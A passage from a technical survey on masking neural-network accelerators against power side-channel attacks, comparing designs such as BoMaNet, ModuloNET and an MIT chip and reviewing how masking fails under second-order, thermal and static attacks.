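The second version also shuffles the order of the neurons, which takes only 16 LUTs. The faster adder contains more AND gates, each of which needs random bits, so the adder and the larger generators that supply those bits used up more than two thirds of the saving. The generators now take up over a third of the design's LUTs. The number of LUTs alone fell from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unmasked design, a ratio that Dubey and colleagues call the "area-delay overhead". The number of flip-flops hardly changed, and LUTs and flip-flops together fell from 5.9 to 5.5 times the unmasked total. The new version passed leakage tests on two short windows of the inference.

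They also tried packing each masked AND gate into a single LUT, without the registers that hold back glitches. This cut the LUTs by a factor of 2.7 and the flip-flops by a factor of 3, but the circuit began to leak after about 270,000 traces. They suggest that the gate might still be good enough, because mathematical attacks that use only a network's outputs can extract similar small networks with a few million queries. That argument doesn't apply to a device that keeps its outputs secret, and 270,000 traces is far fewer than a few million queries.

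### Changing the network to suit the masks

ModuloNET avoids the sign leak and BoMaNet's resource-intensive adder by changing the network so that every sum wraps around at 2¹⁵ (32,768). Negative sums land in the upper half of the range, so the activation function can read the sign from the top bit. Binarised networks also rescale each neuron's sum in a step called batch normalisation, which involves fractions. A binarised neuron uses only the sign of the result, and multiplying by a positive scale factor can't change that sign. Dubey and colleagues therefore kept the factor positive during training and rounded the rest of the normalisation to a whole number, which they added to the bias, so the hardware only has to add whole numbers.

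The range has to be at least twice the size of the largest sum, or positive and negative sums will overlap. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 35.86% with a limit of 2¹³, 1.5% with 2¹⁴ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵, and larger limits did not reduce it further. Accuracy was 0.27 percentage points below that of an ordinary binarised network.

A 15-bit Boolean masked adder like BoMaNet's takes about 716 LUTs, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per cycle. ModuloNET replaces it with two ordinary adders, one for each set of shares. The second adder takes 5 to 10 LUTs, and splitting the input takes 15 random bits per cycle. An ordinary adder also finishes within one cycle, so the chip doesn't have to store the 101 unfinished sums that took up most of the added area in BoMaNet.

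The masked activation circuit, the comparisons in the output layer and the conversions between share types offset some of this saving. Based on the adder alone, Dubey and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to a third of BoMaNet's, but it fell by a factor of 1.8 for LUTs and 1.5 for flip-flops.

The finished design uses 5,635 LUTs (3.1 times as many as the unmasked design) and 5,009 flip-flops (4.5 times as many). Dubey and colleagues report that it uses 42.6% fewer LUTs and 34.2% fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet. An inference takes 840 cycles more than the unmasked design's 2.9 million.

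Random bits are the only resource that ModuloNET uses more of than BoMaNet. Its generators supply 96 bits per cycle, compared with BoMaNet's 73, because the converters, activation circuit and output layer all need their own random bits. If the generators run throughout, they produce about 280 million bits, or 35 megabytes, to classify one image of 784 bytes.

The tiny increase in time is also a little misleading, since an unmasked chip could use the second adder to go faster. *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (Dubey and Aysu, 2023) describes a later design that does this, a programmable masked coprocessor attached to a small general-purpose processor. When the user turns masking off for a layer, both sets of adders work on the same sum, and the layer takes half as long.

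For the leakage tests, the researchers slowed ModuloNET's clock to 1.5 MHz to get cleaner measurements. At that speed, the full network takes 1.9 seconds per inference, so they tested a version with 64 neurons per hidden layer. This smaller network passed with 1 million traces in each group, and a short window of the computation passed with 10 million. They argue that the smaller network adequately represents the full one because the hardware computes one neuron at a time and uses the same circuits for each.

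### Energy on a custom chip

None of these FPGA studies reports energy use, but researchers at MIT measured it on a custom 28-nanometre chip. In *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, Maji (2022) reports 2.1 picojoules for an unmasked multiply-accumulate and 11.5 for a masked one, 5.5 times as much. This increase is a serious drawback for fitness trackers and health monitors, which are among the devices Maji wants to protect.

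The chip uses a three-share threshold implementation, with nine partial products for each AND gate. Its weights have several bits each, whereas those in the FPGA designs are all +1 or −1. Multiplying two multi-bit numbers takes many AND gates, which probably explains much of the extra energy. The chip protects both the inputs and the weights, which it stores in encrypted form and decrypts in a masked circuit.

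*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, MIT's summary of the work, gives the chip's size as 0.159 square millimetres and the area overhead as 64%. This overhead is far lower than on the FPGAs, but it is a percentage of an area that includes the memory. If logic took up a quarter of a chip and masking made the logic five times larger, the whole chip would double in size. Maji also reports that a run of 50 MACs takes 1.4 times as long as without masking. The unmasked MAC failed the leakage test after about 1,200 traces, and the masked one passed with 2 million.

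### Comparing the designs

| Design | Platform | What is masked | Area | Time | Traces in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Kintex-7 FPGA, parallel | All but the sign bits | 2.7× LUTs, 1.8× flip-flops | 2.3× | 100,000 (CPA) |
| BoMaNet | Spartan-6 FPGA, one adder | Everything | 5.4× LUTs, 6.8× flip-flops | 1.035× | 2 million (leakage test) |
| BoMaNet with Kogge–Stone adder | Spartan-6 FPGA, one adder | Everything | 4.7× LUTs, 6.6× flip-flops | 1.03× | 2 million (leakage test, short windows) |
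| ModuloNET | Spartan-6 FPGA, one addition per cycle | Everything except the stored weights | 3.1× LUTs, 4.5× flip-flops | 1.0003× | 2 million (leakage test, smaller network) |
| MIT chip | 28 nm custom chip | Weights and inputs | 1.64×, with memory | 1.4× for 50 MACs | 2 million (leakage test) |

The first four rows are for binarised networks that classify handwritten digits. The MIT chip runs several kinds of small network with multi-bit weights.

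MaskedNet has a much smaller area overhead than BoMaNet, but it uses the same adders twice and so takes more than twice as long as its unmasked version. The two designs are much closer when total area is multiplied by time. Masking increases this product by a factor of about 5.2 in MaskedNet and 6.1 in BoMaNet, compared with 3.6 in ModuloNET. By the same measure, MaskedNet's parallel unmasked baseline is 68 times as efficient as BoMaNet's, so Dubey and colleagues consider a direct comparison of the masked designs unfair.

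The time overhead depends on what the researchers timed. Maji's comparison lists BoMaNet at 101 times the latency, while Dubey and colleagues give an overhead of 3.5%. Both figures are right, because Maji timed 50 MACs in a row, each waiting for the one before, and Dubey and colleagues timed a whole inference, in which the adder works on other neurons in the meantime.

Area ratios also depend on how much of the original design needs no masking. Dubey and colleagues built a second version of ModuloNET for a small convolutional network. Masking added about 3,100 LUTs, not much less than the 3,800 it added to the first version. But the unmasked convolutional design was almost twice as large as the first unmasked design, mainly because it needs extra logic to read the image in small windows. Masking therefore increased the LUT count by a factor of 1.9, compared with 3.1 for the first version.

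To compare several designs more fairly, Dubey and Aysu rescaled their running times to one network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. BoMaNet, ModuloNET and the programmable coprocessor would each need between 410,000 and 467,000 cycles. Their areas, in LUTs plus flip-flops, are 17,457, 10,644 and 8,778 respectively. The rescaling assumes that time is proportional to the number of additions, and Dubey and Aysu say exact comparisons remain difficult.

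### Using random bits more than once

The simplest way to supply randomness is to give every masked AND gate its own fresh bit. Kumar, Gierlichs and Verbauwhede (2026), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Randomness Optimization in First-Order Masked Circuits*, show that many gates can safely share bits. Their method relies on a property of the domain-oriented masking (DOM) gate. With shares a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂ and a random bit r, the gate's first output share is

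a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ r = a₁(b₁ ⊕ b₂) ⊕ r = a₁b ⊕ r.

The random bit that originally masked b has cancelled out and affects nothing after this gate, so another part of the circuit can reuse it. In a seven-gate tree that ANDs eight inputs, only three of the gates' random bits still affect the final output.

Reusing a random bit is unsafe if an attacker could observe both uses at once, because the two copies might cancel and expose a secret. Kumar and colleagues therefore list, for each place where a glitch-extended probe could sit, every random bit it could pick up. No two bits on the same list may share a source. This is a graph colouring problem in which each gate's random bit is a point and a line joins any two bits on the same list. A program colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, and each colour then needs only one physical random bit per cycle. Only the wires that deliver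 the random bits change.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to four kinds of 32-bit adder:

| Adder | Random bits before | Random bits after | Delay in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 31 | 3 | 31 |
| Brent–Kung | 115 | 24 | 9 |
| Sklansky | 161 | 26 | 6 |
| Kogge–Stone | 259 | 27 | 5 |

The Kogge–Stone adder benefits the most in absolute terms. Its need for random bits had used up much of the saving when it replaced BoMaNet's ripple-carry adder, but after optimisation it needs only three more bits than the slower Brent–Kung adder. The random bits have to pass through registers to arrive at the same time as the data, which accounts for about 5 to 11% of the area. The gain also depends on the circuit, because random bits that conflict limit the reduction. Adders work on separate groups of columns, so few of their random bits conflict. In the S-box, the non-linear part of AES, signals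 mix so thoroughly that 91% of pairs conflict, and the number of random bits needed fell only from 68 to 52.

All the optimised circuits passed a leakage test on 100 million simulated traces, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure a physical chip. Their proof covers first-order attacks with glitches, but not the use of the adder inside a larger circuit, which they leave for future work. They suggest refreshing each of the adder's 32 output bits as a possible solution. A neural network would need a safeguard like this because it feeds each sum back into the adder to add the next product. If the refresh took one new random bit per output bit, the Kogge–Stone adder would need 59 random bits, less than a quarter of the original 259. The ripple-carry adder would need 35, more than its original 31.

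## Does a masked network give exactly the same outputs?

When masking uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, the shares always recombine to exactly the number they hide. Training usually produces weights in floating point, so designers have to convert them to whole numbers before masking them. This conversion changes the outputs slightly, with or without masks. Masking can add further errors when the chip divides a shared number.

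### From floating point to whole numbers

Splitting a floating-point number can lose some of its digits. Suppose a format keeps three significant decimal digits, and the chip hides 1.23 by subtracting the random number 457. The result should be −455.77, but the format rounds it to −456, and adding 457 back gives 1. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) gives this loss of precision and the complexity of floating-point arithmetic as two reasons to use fixed-point numbers instead.

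A fixed-point number is a whole number with an agreed divisor. With six bits for the fraction, the divisor is 2⁶ = 64. The chip stores 0.3 as 19, which stands for 19/64, or about 0.297. Converting a network's numbers to a coarser format like this is called quantisation.

Fixed-point numbers add like whole numbers, but multiplying them also multiplies their divisors. To multiply 0.3 by 2.5, the chip computes 19 × 160 = 3,040, and the divisor is now 64 × 64 = 4,096. To return to a divisor of 64, the chip divides 3,040 by 64 and drops the remainder, a step called truncation. In binary, this only takes a shift of six places to the right. The result is 47, which stands for about 0.734 instead of the correct 0.75.

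An unmasked fixed-point network makes all these errors too. Fixed-point arithmetic is also popular on small devices because its circuits are simpler, so a network's owner may have accepted the errors before considering masking.

### Dividing a shared number

Truncation is hard to mask because dividing each share separately doesn't divide the hidden number. For example, 100 can be shared as 200 and 156 modulo 256. Dividing 100 by 16 and rounding down gives 6, but doing the same to each share and adding the results gives 12 + 9 = 21.

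Most of the error comes from wraparound. The shares add up to 356, which is 256 too many. Before the division, the extra 256 disappears because the chip works modulo 256. Dividing by 16 turns it into an extra 16, which stays in the result.

The rest comes from a lost carry. Dividing 200 by 16 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 156 by 16 leaves 12. The remainders add up to 20, enough for one more 16, but the chip has dropped both. The result is therefore 6 + 16 − 1 = 21.

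In general, for k-bit shares x₁ and x₂ of a number x and a divisor of 2ᶠ,

⌊x₁/2ᶠ⌋ + ⌊x₂/2ᶠ⌋ = ⌊x/2ᶠ⌋ + w · 2ᵏ⁻ᶠ − c,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, w is 1 if the shares wrap around and c is 1 if the remainders produce a carry. Both w and c depend on the two shares together, so neither share alone is enough to correct the result.

Athanasiou and colleagues use a cheap rule that usually avoids the large error. It comes from secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on shared data without revealing it to one another. The rule treats the second share as a negative number. Since 156 is the same as −100 modulo 256, the chip can write 100 as 200 − 100. It divides both parts and gets 12 − 6 = 6, the right answer. Other shares of 100 do less well:

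| First share | Second share | Dividing each share | Treating the second share as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 156 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| 210 | 146 | 13 + 9 = 22 | 13 − 6 = 7 |
| 30 | 70 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 − 11 = −10 |

In the second row, the rule is off by 1 because of the dropped remainders. In the third, it is off by 16. The larger error happens whenever the first share is less than 100, which is 39% of the time because 100 is large compared with 256. For a positive number x and a range of 2ᵏ, the chance of this error is x/2ᵏ, so the rule works well if the hidden numbers are much smaller than the range.

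Athanasiou and colleagues use 32-bit words. For hidden numbers up to 2¹⁶, the rule gives a result within 1 of the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁵, or about 99.997%. They describe 99.99% as the chance of a wrong result, but by their formula it is the chance of a result within 1 of the right answer.

An error of 1 is usually harmless, since it represents only 1/64. The rare large error is 2²⁶, which represents about a million. If the sum was positive, it becomes a huge negative number, and ReLU replaces it with zero. If the sum was negative, the neuron outputs about a million instead of zero. One tested network has 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and each neuron truncates once per inference. By the guarantee, at most about 3% of its inferences would contain a large error, as long as the sums stay within the limit.

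### What happened to accuracy

Athanasiou and colleagues compared nine masked networks with unmasked versions that used the same fixed-point weights, which separates the effect of masking from that of quantisation. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, masking changed accuracy by between −0.33 and +0.19 percentage points. The largest drop was in the bigger of two convolutional networks, and the largest gain was in a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They found no pattern by type or size of network.

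The accuracy gains are probably luck, because a small random error can push a borderline image into the right class as easily as the wrong one. For the same reason, unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that the outputs are identical. One network's accuracy did not change, but masking could still have made it misclassify some images and correctly classify as many others. The errors also depend on the random shares, so the same image can produce slightly different scores each time the network runs.

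Errors can build up with depth because every layer truncates. To limit this, the masked network adds up all of a neuron's products before truncating, so a neuron with 784 inputs truncates once instead of 784 times.

These comparisons leave out the accuracy the networks lost in the conversion from floating point, which can matter far more than the effect of masking. The unmasked binarised network in the set classified only 57.61% of the digits correctly, and masking changed that by about a tenth of a percentage point.

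### A masked library for fixed-point networks

Athanasiou and colleagues wrote their gadgets in software, as a C library for ordinary processors. The library splits both the inputs and the weights into two shares, so it can protect weights of any size, unlike designs that rely on weights of +1 and −1. For inputs aᵢ and weights bᵢ, the two shares of the weighted sum are

c₁ = −r + Σ (aᵢ₁bᵢ₂ + aᵢ₂bᵢ₁)

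c₂ = r + Σ (aᵢ₁bᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂bᵢ₂).

The program starts the sums with the random number r and then adds the products one at a time, so this one number hides every intermediate total. As in the masked AND gate, r cancels when the shares recombine, so the calculation is exact up to this point.

ReLU is exact as well. Like ModuloNET, the program converts the sum to Boolean shares to find its sign, then converts the result back. This gives a shared 1 if the sum is positive and a shared 0 if it is negative. The program then multiplies the sum by this shared value. Multiplying by 0 or 1 adds no fractional digits, so the program doesn't have to truncate the product.

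Each gadget provably meets first-order strong non-interference, so designers can connect the gadgets safely. Even the addition gadget uses a fresh random number, because its output shares must be independent of its input shares. The proofs don't cover glitches or transitions. In a leakage test on a microcontroller, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs showed no first-order leak in 1 million traces. It did show a second-order leak, which is expected with two shares.

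Masking turns each multiplication of an input by a weight into four. The fully connected networks ran 5.4 to 5.6 times slower than their unmasked versions, and the two convolutional networks ran 3.3 and 2.3 times slower. Masking also doubles memory use, since the program stores two shares for every number.

These figures depend on reusing random numbers. Giving every weight its own random number made the fully connected networks about 30 times slower. The faster version splits all the weights in a layer with the same random number and reuses the gadgets' random numbers across neurons. A layer with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons then needs 9 random numbers instead of 793,000. The proofs still hold against an attacker who reads one value at a time, and a leakage test with 1 million traces again found no leakage. Reusing random numbers had almost no effect on accuracy, because the program truncates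 just as often.

### Exact truncation

Boolean shares avoid both errors because XOR has no carries and never wraps around. For example, 100 can be split into the Boolean shares 200 and 172. Shifting each share four places to the right gives 12 and 10, and 12 ⊕ 10 gives the correct result, 6. Any other pair of Boolean shares for 100 gives the same result. For negative numbers, the chip fills the empty places on the left with copies of each share's top bit.

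Exact truncation takes extra work because weighted sums need much less computation with arithmetic shares. The chip therefore has to convert each sum to Boolean shares, shift it, and convert it back. Athanasiou and colleagues count six simple operations per neuron for the approximate rule and 174 for their ReLU, which includes a conversion in each direction. If exact truncation took as many operations as ReLU, it would add less than 3% to the operations for a neuron with 784 inputs, whose weighted sum alone takes 6,272. For a neuron with only ten inputs, it would add about 64%.

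*A Masked Hardware Accelerator for Feed-Forward Neural Networks With Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2024) improves an existing arithmetic masking scheme to prevent incorrect results. It also adapts the scheme to hardware, where glitches matter, and shows that the individual modules are secure against glitch-extended probes. The FPGA version passed a leakage test with 2 million traces.

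The accelerator is up to 38 times as fast as masked software and has about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked accelerators. A masked network can therefore give correct results at high speed. But both figures compare the accelerator only with other masked designs, so they don't show how much overhead the correction adds or how much faster an unmasked version would be.

### Binarised networks

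A binarised network can avoid truncation. Its weights are +1 and −1, so multiplying by them adds no fractional digits, and the activation function depends only on the sign of the sum. The masked version must still compute that sign correctly, because if the true sum is 0 and the chip computes −1, the activation flips from +1 to −1.

In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) built masked software for such a network. They found that some existing gadgets were flawed and reduced accuracy, and removed them. Their own first-order gadgets cover the activation function and argmax, which finds the highest score. Both operations need the sign of a shared number, which the software finds using lookup tables of precomputed answers. They report a 42% improvement in performance over Athanasiou and colleagues' method.

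The code released with *ARMOR* also checks whether masking loses information. The test network has 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the loss was zero for the individual hidden neurons, the hidden layer, the output layer and the final output. This is stronger evidence than an unchanged accuracy score, because errors at different neurons can't cancel out unnoticed. The test covered 5.12 million hidden activations, so an error that affected one activation in 32,768 would have shown up about 156 times.

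The network still mislabelled 1,097 of the images, for an accuracy of 89.03%, but those errors come from the network itself rather than from masking. Athanasiou and colleagues' binarised network also had 512 hidden neurons, and its accuracy was more than 31 percentage points lower. That gap is more than 280 times the largest change in accuracy that masking caused in either network.

### When the outputs match bit for bit

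A masked design is bit-exact if its output shares recombine to the same bits as the unmasked output, for every input and every choice of random numbers. The comparison is with an unmasked network that uses the same whole-number weights, word length and rounding. The masked design is bit-exact with respect to the original floating-point network only if the masked design's number format can represent every number in that network's calculations.

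Masked weighted sums always equal the unmasked ones if the unmasked chip also wraps around on overflow. Some chips instead stop at the largest number they can represent. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, such a chip computes 100 + 50 as 127, but masked shares wrap around and recombine to −106. The masked design can match the chip only by using wider words and then applying the same limit, which requires a masked comparison.

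Comparisons also need spare room, and one extra bit is enough. A chip can find the larger of two scores by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If the scores are 100 and −50, the difference is 150, which an 8-bit chip without the extra bit stores as −106, so it picks the wrong score.

Changes that designers make to a network before masking it can reduce its accuracy, even if the masking itself does not. ModuloNET lost a little accuracy because its designers altered and retrained the network to suit the masks, and an unmasked copy of the altered network would have the same loss. Skipping operations at random, by contrast, changes the results during inference, even if the remaining arithmetic is exact.

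## Where does masking fail?

The security proofs for masking assume that each share leaks independently of the others, that the attacker cannot predict the random numbers, and that the attacker reads only a limited number of values. The proofs apply to real power traces only if those readings are also noisy. A chip that violates any of these assumptions can leak its secrets even if its designers followed the scheme exactly.

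### Combining two measurements

First-order masking uses two shares, so an attacker can learn about the secret by measuring both, which is called a second-order attack. Suppose a secret bit x is +1 or −1, and the chip splits it into two shares, also +1 or −1, whose product is x. (This is Boolean masking with 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1.) Each measurement is one share plus noise. Either measurement alone averages to zero whatever x is, but their product averages to x.

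Multiplying the measurements also multiplies their noise. If each share has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of σ², the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1/σ². The product of the two measurements has a variance of (1 + σ²)², and only 1 of that comes from x, so

ρ² = 1 / (1 + σ²)² = (SNR / (1 + SNR))².

Masking of order d uses at least d + 1 shares, so the attacker has to multiply d + 1 measurements. The number of traces needed for the correct guess to stand out by a factor of k becomes

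N ≈ k² · ((1 + SNR) / SNR)^(d+1).

When the SNR is small, this is proportional to SNR^−(d+1). With k = 4, the rule gives:

| SNR | No masking | First-order masking | Second-order masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 1,900 | 21,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 163,000 | 16 million |
| 0.001 | 16,000 | 16 million | 16 billion |

Each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by a hundred or a thousand on a noisy chip, but only doubles it at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. In *Static Power SCA of Sub-100 nm CMOS ASICs*, Moos therefore describes masking schemes as insecure in low-noise environments.

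The attacker also has to find the two moments at which the chip handles the shares. One BoMaNet trace has 15 million samples, or more than 100 trillion pairs of samples. But hardware often processes both shares in the same clock cycle, and then the attacker only needs the variance at a single moment. Attackers can also train a neural network to find the leak. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis* (2025) examined what such networks had learned and used that knowledge to recover the secret masks.

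Dubey and colleagues ran a second-order leakage test on all of BoMaNet and found no leak in 1 million traces. This is weak evidence of security, because 32 copies of its AND gate had clearly failed the same kind of test with only 500,000 traces. They stopped at 1 million because a longer test would have taken too much time.

Second-order attacks succeeded against a copy of ModuloNET that Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) built from its published description in *Bake It Till You Make It*. The copy had 100 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The attacks took about 200,000 traces each for the hidden and output layers. With the random number generator switched off, ordinary attacks took 230,000 traces for the hidden layer and 70,000 for the output layer. Masking therefore less than tripled the number of traces needed for the output layer and did not increase it for the hidden layer.

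The rule predicts a far larger increase. If the ordinary attack on the unmasked hidden layer needed 230,000 traces only because of noise, the attack on the masked layer should have needed billions. One possible explanation is that the ordinary attack needed so many traces because its leakage model was inaccurate, which the rule does not account for.

### Shuffling the neurons

To make second-order attacks harder, Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to the version of BoMaNet with the Kogge–Stone adder. For each layer, the chip starts at a random neuron, continues to the last one, and then goes back to compute those it skipped. The neurons in a layer don't depend on one another, so the order doesn't affect the result.

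With 1,024 neurons, the attacker's target appears at a given moment in only one trace out of 1,024, which cuts the correlation by a factor of 1,024. The number of traces needed is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so it rises by a factor of 1,024², or about a million. Dubey and colleagues put the usual factor for block ciphers at around a hundred, because ciphers have fewer operations that can be reordered.

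The estimate of a million assumes that the attacker looks at only one moment in each trace. If the attacker instead adds up the results from all 1,024 moments at which the neuron could appear, the sum always includes the signal. The noise variance grows by a factor of 1,024, so the attack takes about 1,024 times as many traces, a thousandth of the estimate. There are also only 1,024 possible orders, and an attacker who could recognise the starting neuron in a trace could realign the traces.

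A fully random order would allow many more arrangements, but Dubey and colleagues rejected it because it needs extra area and because drawing unbiased random positions can take a varying amount of time, which might leak information. In software, the shuffle can leak because the standard method, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, uses a division whose power use reveals each swap. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) masked this step. Compared with the unprotected shuffle, this made a layer of 100 neurons 4% slower and a layer of 1,000 neurons 0.5% slower.

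Dubey and colleagues write in their introduction that shuffling gives second-order security up to at least 3 million traces, but the tests they report for the shuffled version are all first-order. In one of these tests, they found no leak in the frequency spectrum of 2 million traces, where shifts in timing matter much less.

### Heat and shares that affect each other

The shares of a secret pass through separate logic, but the logic uses the same power supply. When one part of the chip draws current, the voltage in other parts can drop slightly, which changes how much power they use. A simple model of two shares L₁ and L₂ is

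P = L₁ + L₂ + c · L₁ · L₂,

where c measures how strongly they affect each other. If c is 0, the average power does not depend on the secret. Otherwise it shifts by c · x, because the product of the shares is x. The circuit has then combined the shares before any measurement noise comes in, so an ordinary first-order attack can work.

Mehta and colleagues used heat to strengthen this effect. Temperature changes how fast transistors switch, which changes when signals arrive and how the two sets of shares overlap. When they heated the air around their FPGA from 25 °C to 61.5 °C, the delay of a flip-flop fell from 793 to 783 picoseconds, and the delay of a chain of ten lookup tables (LUTs) fell from 85 to 77 picoseconds.

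The heat can come from the accelerator itself. Neural network chips often store inputs in on-chip memory, which warms up when its contents keep changing. Anyone who controls the inputs can therefore influence the temperature. In the experiment, the chip reached 42.1 °C with ordinary inputs and 72.9 °C with rapidly changing ones. The higher temperature is still within the FPGA's permitted range, so it would not set off an over-temperature alarm.

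At normal temperature, the masked design passed a first-order leakage test with 2 million traces. When hot, it failed. First-order attacks on the masked design gave these results:

| Condition | Traces for hidden layer | Traces for output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | Failed with 1 million | Failed with 500,000 |
| Heated by its own memory | 880,000 | About 200,000 |
| Heated in a climate chamber | 70,000 | 110,000 |

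The random number generator's output looked normal throughout, so the assumption that failed was that the shares were independent. The exact trace counts are less certain. In the climate chamber, attacking the masked hidden layer took fewer traces than attacking the unmasked one had at normal temperature, and Mehta and colleagues leave the detailed theory to future work.

The experiment also used more memory than the small network needed, which added heat. A leakage test requires its own inputs, so Mehta and colleagues added 120 memory blocks and changed their contents while the test ran. They argue that a full-size network with 784 inputs would contain more memory than this. A power estimation tool predicted that a larger FPGA, able to hold such a network, would reach 64.2 °C at room temperature. They measured the chip temperatures on a different board because the one they attacked had no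 temperature sensor.

Designers could keep the inputs in external memory, but fetching them would slow the accelerator. They could also arrange the on-chip memory to use less power, although nobody has shown how this would affect the leak. Mehta and colleagues recommend checking for unexpected leakage in designs with a lot of memory or flip-flops, which in practice means testing them at high temperatures.

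De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi, whose work Mehta and colleagues build on, had earlier found that conditions other than temperature affect how soon a correctly masked FPGA design leaks, including supply voltage, clock frequency and circuit size. Masked software has similar problems. Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) broke a theoretically secure masked program for post-quantum cryptography on a processor that reorders instructions as it runs them. They also found that the leakage changed with clock frequency, and suggest running such programs only at tested frequencies.

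### Flaws in the joins between circuits

Mehta and colleagues' first copy of ModuloNET leaked even without heat, and the leakage test detected it with 100,000 traces. The verification tool VERICA traced the leak to the circuit that converts activations from Boolean to arithmetic shares. The chip stored each activation as two one-bit shares and added the 14 random bits needed for the conversion only after reading the shares back from memory. The circuit passed the ordinary probing test but failed the one that accounts for glitches.

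Adding the random bits before storing the shares fixed the leak. Mehta and colleagues think the original chip may have avoided the flaw, since it passed its own leakage tests, but they could not check because its code was not public.

Gadgets are harder to connect securely at higher orders. A design that adds a third share to resist second-order attacks must withstand an attacker with two probes, which can sit in different gadgets. Together, the two readings can reveal the secret, as in Gross and Mangard's second-order scheme. In *Compact Yet Fast*, Mirigaldi, Martina and Masera (2026) used domain-oriented masking (DOM) to protect Ascon, a lightweight cipher, and warn that DOM gadgets are not guaranteed to compose securely at higher orders. They ran leakage tests on first- and second-order versions, but such tests cannot rule out a flaw.

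Designers can avoid the problem by using composable gadgets, such as those that meet the PINI definition. Dubey and colleagues mention higher-order masking as a possible extension of BoMaNet but warn that simply extending a first-order scheme can introduce flaws inside gadgets and between them.

### Predictable random numbers

Masks protect a secret only if the attacker cannot predict them. BoMaNet generates its masks with Trivium, a standard cipher that can produce up to 2⁶⁴ random-looking bits from an 80-bit key. The chip must load a new key before those bits run out. BoMaNet uses 73 bits per cycle at 24 million cycles per second, so even a single generator could supply it for more than 300 years on one key.

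Restarting the chip is a more realistic danger. If the chip always started with the same key, it would use the same masks after every reset. Averaging over many traces would then no longer cancel out the masks, and an ordinary first-order attack could succeed. The key therefore has to come from a source that gives a new, unpredictable value at every restart.

### Reading a chip that has stopped

An attacker normally gets only one measurement of each set of shares, because the chip draws new random numbers for each inference. But if the chip stops mid-computation, the shares stay in its registers, and the attacker can measure them repeatedly to average out the noise. Averaging 400 measurements raises the SNR 400-fold. At an original SNR of 0.01, the rule above would then give 25 averaged traces for first-order masking, instead of 163,000 single ones, and a third share would add only six more.

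Even when nothing is switching, stored bits slightly change the current a chip draws, how its power network reflects radio waves, and how its transistors reflect laser light. Static side-channel attacks use these effects. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, stopped an FPGA by lowering its supply voltage until the logic no longer switched but the registers kept their data. Sensors on the chip detected the stopped clock, but the circuit meant to overwrite the secrets no longer worked.

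Mitard and colleagues attacked a circuit running the cipher AES with three-share masking, which is meant to withstand an attacker who combines any two values. After profiling the chip with 20,000 traces, they recovered all 24 bits of the three shares of one key byte by measuring a single frozen state 400 times. In the final version of their paper (2026), they also extracted secret data from a protected cipher module used in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

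They did not test a neural network. A masked accelerator keeps its shares in the same kinds of registers, so it would probably have the same weakness. ModuloNET could be even more exposed because it stores its weights unmasked.

The number of weights would slow the attacker down, though. The laser method took about 35 minutes to scan one flip-flop, and ModuloNET has about 2.9 million one-bit weights. Reading them one at a time at that speed would take more than 190 years, although scanning many bits at once would be faster. The AES key, by contrast, is only a few hundred bits long even when split into three shares.

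Adding shares is a poor defence here, because the attacker only has to read a few more bits. Mitard and colleagues instead improved an existing clock sensor and showed that the new version withstood their attack. Designers can also route the supply line through the inner layers of the circuit board or put the board in an enclosure that detects tampering. According to CASA's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips*, the team reported the problem to the manufacturers AMD and Microchip.

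### What masking leaves visible

Masking randomises the numbers in a computation but leaves its schedule unchanged, so an attacker may still see how many layers the network has and how long each one takes. According to Puškáč and colleagues, Batina and colleagues could see the number of layers and neurons in the traces of the unprotected networks they attacked, and could identify the type of activation function from timing.

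BoMaNet performs one addition per cycle, so the number of cycles a layer takes is roughly its number of inputs times its number of neurons. The first hidden layer takes about 792,000 cycles. An attacker who knows that the image has 784 pixels can divide by 784 to get 1,010 neurons. The next layer takes about 1.02 million cycles, and dividing by 1,010 gives its size too.

Dubey and colleagues do not try to keep a network's architecture secret, arguing that a thief who knows only the architecture still needs the training data and computing power to make a working copy. Mehta and colleagues consider the architecture a valuable asset and point out that ModuloNET does not protect it. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker recover the weights with correlation power analysis (CPA).

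A network too large for on-chip memory has to fetch its weights from outside, and the amount and timing of that traffic can show where one layer ends and the next begins. BoMaNet avoids this by keeping the whole network on the chip, and it takes the same time for every input. Masking the arithmetic does not protect weights during transfer to the chip. They need separate encryption, and Dubey and colleagues exclude attacks on this transfer from their threat model.

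A designer could hide the layer sizes by adding dummy inputs and neurons until every layer takes the same time. In BoMaNet, giving all four layers 1,010 inputs and 1,010 neurons would make inference take about 39% longer, and an attacker could still count the layers.

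## How does inexact arithmetic make weights harder to extract?

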